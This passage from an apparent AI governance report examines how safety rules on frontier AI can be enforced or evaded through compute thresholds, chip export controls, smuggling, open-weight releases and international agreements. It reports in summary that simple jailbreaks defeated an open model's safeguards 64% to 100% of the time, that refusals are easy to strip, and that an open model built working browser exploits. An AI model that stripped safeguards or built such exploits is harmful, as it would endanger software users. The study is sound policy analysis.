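If the computing power needed to train the model fell threefold each year, then after a little under two years a site too small for satellites to pick out could train it within a year. Such a site could do so after three years if the requirement fell twofold each year, or after about 11 months if it fell tenfold. If hardware limits came into wide use only in mid-2032, the threefold rate would by then have cut the requirement about 420-fold, and 1,000 H100s could train the model in a week.

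Controls on computing power are better suited to holding today's frontier developers to an alignment tax than to stopping others from catching up. The most capable model at any time still takes the most compute, so its developer still needs enormous data centers. But developers outside the rule's reach can reproduce last year's frontier model with ever fewer chips.

The two trends are reasons to change thresholds in opposite directions. As frontier models grow, a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, and Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶. As efficiency improves, dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. The EU can change its threshold but has no formula for doing so. It would do better to combine a high threshold with capability tests for smaller models than to look for one number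 that serves both purposes.

A developer can get around a training threshold without any general gain in efficiency by fine-tuning an existing model, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or enlarging a model after its first training. If a company downloads a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and adds another 10²⁴, a count of only the new work includes about 1% of the total. Legislators can fix that by counting the original training too.

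Compute used after training is harder to count. A model that runs longer on each question can perform better than expected from its training compute, and a model that is otherwise safe may become dangerous when given more compute per question. A threshold on training compute misses this extra compute, but a limit on chips or cloud access would cover it, because it still runs on chips that someone had to buy or rent.

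### What American export controls have achieved

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The controls have changed direction several times since then.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a separate rule that had extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, and began deciding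 case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

The controls have since tightened. Guidance on 31 May confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). On 19 November a new rule partly closed a larger gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

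The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running all year at the speed assumed earlier, they would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company could rent that much computing power from each of several unconnected data centres without triggering the rule. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), such a company may also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

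Such frequent changes make chip controls less effective as a means of enforcement. A buyer that expects the rules to change again can wait for them to loosen, or stock up while they are loose. A government that wanted to use chip controls to enforce a safety rule would have to convince developers that it would not lift the penalty during the next trade negotiation.

#### Smuggling and prosecution

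Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate from its private data that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China despite the restrictions. That is enough power for 1.5 million H100s at about one kilowatt each, or for fewer newer chips, which draw more.

Anyone can use public trade figures to estimate the value of restricted AI chips that reach China through other countries. Taiwan records where it ships a server, whereas China records where the server was made. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan therefore counts it as an export to Malaysia, while China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap is ordinary servers that no rule restricts, but servers from Indonesia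 and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. The private estimate is several times larger. It may cover more years, and it can include routes the trade figures miss, such as re-export from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. CSET considers the smuggling indisputable but its volume unknown, which seems the safest conclusion.

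Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under suspicion, but that the Justice Department is also investigating. The department has won smaller cases. In December 2025 it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The next month, BIS opened the way for legal sales of the H200 to China.

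Huang (2026) argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company could stop chip smuggling alone. The claim is convenient for Nvidia, but it fits the evidence, since sellers see only their own customers and the chips change hands several times.

The controls still have an effect when chips are smuggled, because smuggled chips cost more, take longer to arrive and are hard to gather in very large numbers in one place. A frontier developer that depends on a steady supply of the newest chips would suffer much more from a ban than a company that needs a few thousand.

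### Privacy, power and rival suppliers

Monitoring compute could expose people's private work or a company's trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest leaving small-scale computing alone, and cloud companies could count chip-hours without reading anyone's data or code. If a provider had to report customers who reached a tenth of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a customer would have to use about 7 million H100-hours to be reported. One chip running all year uses 8,760. But if regulators lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ to keep up with better algorithms, eight chips running for a year would trigger a report. The privacy objection will become stronger as thresholds fall.

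A more serious problem with chips that a government can disable remotely is that whoever controls the switch could use it against a foreign country or a political opponent. Ansari expects many states to refuse chips that give one government such power. Some researchers would require several governments to approve each use, but no prototype of such a system exists, and nobody has settled what happens if one government doesn't reply. Refusing to sell new chips is a milder penalty that gives a government less power to abuse, but it leaves existing systems running.

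Export controls also give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls create a market for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers that subsidies alone could not. He writes for investors, and the $70 billion refers to a market opportunity rather than to chips that Chinese factories have made. The usual reply is that China would want its own chips anyway, and that controls on chipmaking machines slow it down. Sastry and colleagues note that some experts think factories could make advanced chips without ASML's best machines, but much less efficiently. China may therefore be able to get the compute it needs by paying more.

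A threat to cut off chips works only against a customer that still depends on the supplier. If the US sells H200 chips to Chinese developers, it preserves some of that dependence but gives them more compute now. If it refuses, they will have less compute for a few years, but may then have a supplier that the US cannot influence. American developers have no such alternative at present, so controlling chips would be a much stronger way to enforce a safety rule in the US than in China.

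## Open-weight models as a way around safety costs

An open-weight release can undercut a safety rule without anyone breaking it. The bypass has four steps:

1. A developer that is outside the rules, or exempt from them, trains a capable model.
2. It publishes the weights. After that, it can't monitor how people use their copies, ban anyone, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model.
3. Other people run the model on their own or rented machines. They can remove the safeguards that came with it, and they don't have to add any.
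4. Covered developers now compete with a product that never bore their costs.

Giving a model away can be good business. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it was short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips.

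Open models are also cheap to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Little of that difference can come from skipped safety work, since complying with current laws costs so little. Open models put much more pressure on safety rules that impose delay. If a company tests a finished model for three months and an equally good open model appears in the meantime, many customers will use the open model instead of waiting.

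Some customers will still pay for closed models because they need the best model available. Interconnects AI describes a market in which people keep buying access to the most intelligent closed model, while tasks that open models have learned to do become far cheaper.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index of AI progress. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

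A gap measured this way grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Its index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

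Timing explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, when the same scores would have given a gap of about four to six months. Epoch AI also made its comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. A model can also be close to the frontier overall but further behind at hacking, especially if its developer has tried to limit that skill, as Moonshot did.

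Two government institutes, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have made their own estimates. CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source | Open model | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
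| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up at hacking.

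The measured gap also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that they do so more aggressively with open-weight models. The true gap may therefore be somewhat larger than public scores suggest.

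### What the gap protects

A safeguard on closed models keeps a dangerous capability from criminals only until an open model has it. If that takes four months, even a perfect safeguard delays them by only four months.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could build complete exploits unaided. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, that these partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability.

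In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. This was slightly premature. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, scored 21% on a benchmark of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, but Uren's argument was much stronger two months later.

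The true gap is probably wider than public releases show. Raschka counts only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was five months behind Anthropic in December, not three.

The extra two months would matter to a company deciding whether to pause. They wouldn't help it keep customers, because customers can buy only what is on sale, and they would protect the public only if someone used the time to prepare. Keeping a model private might also slow open-weight developers that train on closed models' answers. Those developers have unreleased models too, but Moonshot, at least, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 12 days after it began selling access on 23 October.

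### How laws treat open models

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of the most powerful open models therefore have the same duties as developers of comparable closed ones.

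But a capable open model may fall below that threshold. Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters. If a tenth of them are active at a time, as in many large models, training would reach 10²⁵ operations only after about 52 trillion tokens, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after 520 trillion. These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which could add a lot of compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

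The EU's rules are weaker once a model's weights have been released. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so someone who does it normally doesn't take on those duties. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how both the EU AI Act and its code of practice cover open-weight releases.

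California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but its revenue threshold can have the same effect. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. Another doubling would bring it to $210 million, well below the $500 million at which most of the law's duties begin. Even if Z.ai passed that threshold, California would struggle to fine a company that is based in Beijing and releases its model weights for free.

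US export law generally does not restrict technology that anyone can already obtain. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some closed models but not published ones. A developer can therefore avoid this kind of control by publishing its model's weights.

### Safeguards on Chinese open models

Chinese open models have safeguards, but they are uneven. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking tasks, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

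Those tests measure only what someone can get by asking, without altering the model. The nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result, with GLM-5.2 refusing none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues' simple attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but the result fits what the government testers found on the earlier model.

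China's government has favoured open release, calling for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The main Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Moonshot went further and stated as a principle that it does not want its open models to advance the frontier of hacking ability. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders cannot check this because the comparison uses Moonshot's own benchmark. A few weeks' delay is a small alignment tax, but both companies accepted it voluntarily.

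### The case for open weights

Open weights can lower the alignment tax by making safety research easier. Researchers outside AI companies need them to look inside a model or retrain it. Huang and colleagues, for example, measured the tax on reasoning by retraining a model. AISI also uses open models for some of its safety research.

Open models have other benefits for users, who can run them on private data without sending anything to the developer, adapt them to one task, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Competition also keeps prices down. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have strong defensive tools too, not just a few closed companies and their chosen partners.

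The argument about power is probably the hardest to answer. If only a few companies control the most capable AI, they and their governments can decide who gets to use it. When the June export order cut every customer off from Anthropic's best models, a hospital or a foreign ministry with its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised a different concern. He wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", and called this "a dystopian hellscape" (quoted by Krywko). He is not a neutral judge, because OpenAI would lose a great deal of money in such a world.

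Most of these benefits would remain if weights were released a few months late. A safety researcher can still learn much from a model that is a few months old, and a company that wants privacy can still use one. A delay would do more to weaken the argument about power, because people who have only older models still depend on the closed developers for the best ones. Releasing weights also discloses much less than the full publication of research that would ease the race in Gan's model.

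### Testing the remedies

A law could require outside testing before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private. It could also make Moonshot's principle binding by prohibiting anyone from publishing the weights of any model more dangerous than closed models that had been public for three months. Defenders would then know the minimum time they had to prepare. Amazon would presumably obey such a rule, but Z.ai and Moonshot might not, and a single prohibited release by either would end the protection for everyone. This remedy needs China's cooperation more than any other remedy does.

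Refusals are easy to undo because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Moonshot tried to remove some of it by taking security-related material out of two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to Maier, the model then succeeded 81.0% of the time, instead of 90.5%, on the company's own test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws. It failed twice as often but was still very capable. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which customers want, so removing data may work better for narrower subjects, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, though a determined user could train the model on the missing material.

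Most businesses don't run large models themselves but buy access from a hosting company or cloud provider. A law could require these hosts to screen requests and ban abusers, as closed developers do. Hosts would then bear part of the alignment tax, so the law would work quite well against businesses using open-weight models to avoid safety costs.

A rule for hosts does less against criminals. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes, so it fits on one server with eight H100 chips, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. The original Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs five such servers. A criminal group could buy one server or rent it under a false name. The hardware barrier also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year. The rule could therefore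 extend the protection from a few months to perhaps a year.

Companies can use the strongest closed models to repair software before open models can attack it, but the fixes must also reach users quickly. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed this with Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could read files and steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. In this case, the days or weeks between writing a fix and delivering it mattered more than the months between closed and open models. Software makers can shorten the delay in delivering fixes without any new law.

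In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argued that the strain on security teams from a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October was a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing software. That may be right for hacking, where a repair can reach millions of computers in a day, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce. If an open model turned out to be misaligned, its developer could publish a corrected version, but everyone running the old one would have to choose to replace it.

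## Development and sales outside the regulated states

Even if nobody published model weights, a strict national rule could lose some of its effect through leakage across borders, which takes three forms:

- **Relocation:** a developer moves its training, staff or headquarters to a state with laxer rules.
- **Withdrawal:** a developer stays where it is but withholds products from the strict state, or sells them there later.
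- **Switching:** customers buy from foreign suppliers that don't pay the alignment tax.

How development or sales are most likely to shift outside the regulated states depends on whom the law binds. If it binds everyone who trains a model in the country, developers have a reason to train elsewhere. If it binds everyone who sells there, as the EU AI Act does, developers cannot avoid it by training elsewhere, but they can still stay out of the market. A law that binds only a country's own companies puts them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals in every market.

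### Relocation

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters, staff or training because of an AI safety law. The best-known threat came in May 2023, when Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

This is weak evidence that developers would stay under a stricter law. Compliance has cost them so little that they have had little reason to move, and the American state laws would still apply to them even if they did.

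Companies move computing to other countries when a rule is restrictive enough. Chinese developers barred from buying American chips rented them abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power and land, and many companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. Neither rule concerned AI safety. Data centre builders generally look for cheap power, land, quick permits and willing investors, and no one seems to have studied whether safety law affects where they build.

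American developers might find it hard to move abroad. After the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, a company might need a licence to take its best models out of the country.

Emissions pricing provides a longer record of how regulation affects production elsewhere. If a carbon price cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and causes 14 extra tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 14%. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found that average, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. Studies of actual policies have had mixed results. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had shifted production abroad, although permits were cheap for much of the period and many factories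 got them free. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, raised the carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without such targets by about 8%.

The carbon figures support the view that a small cost drives few companies away. They provide little evidence about the effect of a delay of months, which could make an AI developer lose its lead. Leakage also does more damage in AI. A carbon price with 14% leakage still achieves 86% of the intended cut in emissions, but a single AI developer outside a safety rule could overtake the others or cause the disaster the rule is meant to prevent, as a foreign rival can in Gan's model.

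### Products withheld from Europe

Withdrawal from regulated markets is much better documented. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to their release in the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its models in the EU.

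The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

British data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, yet the UK had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Some of the delay therefore came from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce without weakening the rule.

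Claude 3 Opus was the only model that Europeans had to wait for while it was ranked first. Its web version reached the EU 71 days late, though software developers there could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed no public releases.

The autumn's new AI agents reached the EU late. OpenAI launched Dots, assistants that keep working after the user closes the app, on 29 September, and Swedish subscribers got them 64 days later, according to Techkoll's *Dots har kommit till Sverige* (2026). Meta launched its rival product, Muse, on 8 September (Faisal, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, 2026) and released it in the EU 90 days later, on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). Data protection may explain the delay, because these agents read people's email and use their accounts, but companies also often launch at home first for commercial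 reasons.

A company that wants a law changed has a motive to blame that law for product delays. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. The dispute over Apple's new assistant shows how hard it is to tell which explanation is right. In June, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that EU users would get Siri AI on Macs but not on iPhones and iPads. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. It said equal access would expose users' private data to any assistant, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to phase in a safer form of access over 18 months.

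The Commission's spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The two sides were still giving different accounts in August (Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*). Both accounts are consistent with Apple being able to comply but deciding that the burden was too great. GovAI relied on public sources to assign causes, so its figure of 56 may include some cases like this.

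There is even less evidence of customers switching suppliers over safety costs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that a foreign substitute shortens any advantage the US gains by holding a model back, using Chinese releases as its examples. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model, 11 days before anyone could download the weights, so foreign customers could use it without their own chips. But there seem to be no public figures on how many customers left Anthropic when the June order cut them off from its best models.

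### When one market's rules spread

A large market's rules can also spread to other countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines whether the EU's AI rules would spread this way. In a de facto Brussels effect, companies sell the EU-compliant version of a product elsewhere too, because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions. In a de jure effect, other governments copy the law.

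The de facto effect is more likely when the market is too large to abandon, its rules are stricter than others' and competently enforced, customers will put up with a higher price or a weaker product, and a second version is expensive. An invented company shows how these conditions interact. It earns a profit of 100, of which 20 comes from the strict state. Wherever it sells the compliant version, it loses a fixed share of its profit, and keeping two versions costs it 9. The table shows how much profit it would lose in total:

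| Share of profit lost by complying | Comply everywhere | Keep two versions | Leave the strict state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 30% | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 60% | 60 | 21 | 20 |

If the alignment tax is 10%, the company follows the strict state's rule worldwide. At 30%, it follows the rule only where required, and at 60% it leaves the strict state. The Brussels effect therefore works best for spreading a small alignment tax.

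The effect of a regulation on sales elsewhere also depends on the kind of alignment tax it imposes. If the EU required developers to train a model differently, they would probably sell the European version everywhere, because keeping two versions would require an expensive second training run. A compulsory wait before release would still let developers sell the same model elsewhere in the meantime, so the EU is poorly placed to impose a worldwide delay by itself.

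#### The forecast and what happened

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest de facto effect in some of the uses the AI Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. That forecast is still untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, according to the Ukrainian business site Ekonomichna Pravda. They also thought general-purpose models might be affected. But the leading American developers were publishing safety frameworks before the EU's code of practice existed, so it is hard to credit the EU with much of what those developers do outside it.

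They were right to doubt that the Digital Markets Act would have a strong effect abroad. Apple has simply offered Europeans a different product.

Few governments seem to have copied the EU's approach to frontier models. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) noted that the UK had little binding AI legislation to show for a year of promises, and predicted that American influence would last. Within the US, other states have followed California instead. Siegmann and Anderljung raised the possibility of a "California effect" on federal law, but this has not happened yet.

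Siegmann and Anderljung considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because the US would probably not legislate more strictly than the EU. The June export order produced one without legislation when Anthropic withdrew its two models worldwide. This was an extreme form of the mechanism they had described, because Anthropic could not maintain two versions at short notice.

### Tying market access to worldwide conduct

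A state could rule out the two-version strategy by admitting only developers that follow its safety rule everywhere. The invented company would then accept a worldwide tax of up to 20, the profit it earns in the strict state. If several states that together provide 70 of its profit adopted the same condition, it would accept up to 70. The threat of exclusion can't sustain a worldwide tax larger than the profit from the excluded sales, and it doesn't affect a state-funded project that doesn't need foreign customers.

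Exclusion also hurts the state that imposes it. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*, non-EU companies provide about 80% of the digital products, services and infrastructure used in Europe. A government whose hospitals and businesses depend on an American model will hesitate to ban it, and the developer knows this. A threat of exclusion is more believable when customers can easily replace the supplier. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a scenario in which the EU uses trade and its large market to push developers of open models to release them more responsibly. Even then, users could download the weights from abroad.

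### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed applying the condition to countries instead of companies. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum safety standards. A new International AI Organization checks whether each country's laws and enforcement meet them.
2. National regulators deal with the developers themselves, so foreign inspectors have less chance to learn their secrets.
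3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to them.
4. In the strongest version, a country must write these bans into its own law before it can be certified.

The fourth step deals with a common weakness of sanctions. Each country would prefer that the others give up the trade, so enforcement tends to break down. Under this scheme, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certification. The scheme is modelled on existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start without waiting for the rest.

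The import ban looks hard to apply. If an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design the brakes of a car, customs officers could not tell by examining the car. Chips and direct sales of AI services are much easier to control, which suggests starting with those.

The scheme also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues thought would take longer to control. A state could exploit that gap by moving a frontier project into its defence ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing laws in many of the countries it studied have defence exemptions like the EU's.

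### Tariffs on countries that stay out

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a penalty that does not require tracing how much carbon was released in making each import. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, hardly any cooperation was stable without a penalty. Small tariffs were enough to hold a large group of countries to a price of $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff was not enough at $100.

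An AI club could work the same way. Suppose a country exports $200 billion of goods a year to the members. A 3% tariff would cost it at most about $6 billion a year, if its exporters bore the whole tariff and sold as much as before. That is far more than today's safety laws cost, so joining would be an easy choice. If the club required a slowdown that cost the country $20 billion a year, it would take a tariff of at least 10% to match that. A government that expects advanced AI to decide its military security may refuse to join at any tariff its trading partners would be willing to impose.

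The members would also need to be large. A club of middle-sized countries could put a tariff on American goods, but the US could retaliate with its own. Nordhaus accepted that trade law would probably have to change to allow such penalties.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with 24 countries and now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

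Trade restrictions helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers. Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply and support from a fund that started with $240 million for 1991 to 1993. In 1993 the members decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose, on goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions, would face the same difficulty.

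As with CFCs, a few companies make most of the chips, and members can refuse to sell them. But restricting CFCs was much easier. Chemical companies could develop substitutes and sell those instead, whereas a developer that delays a frontier model has nothing equally good to sell. The benefits were also clearer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits more than 100 times as large. The US therefore had good reason to join without being threatened, and the trade restrictions were needed only to bring in more reluctant countries.

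Violations of the Montreal Protocol leave evidence in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The breach took several years to expose, even though instruments could detect the chemical from another country. A hidden training run releases nothing comparable that could be detected from abroad.

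## An agreement between the United States and China

Trade penalties might bring most countries into an AI safety agreement, but probably not the United States or China. The leading developers are all based in one or the other, and each country is large enough to keep developing AI alone. If either stays out, the other can sustain an alignment tax only while it stays ahead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The six-month figure dates from late 2025, and by December 2026 the gap between the two countries' best public models was nearer three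 months.

### When a moratorium serves each side

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a purely self-interested state would ever stop racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In the paper's model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it eventually wins, its AI is safe. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states.

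The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **Δ, the capability gap.** Zero means that the states are level.
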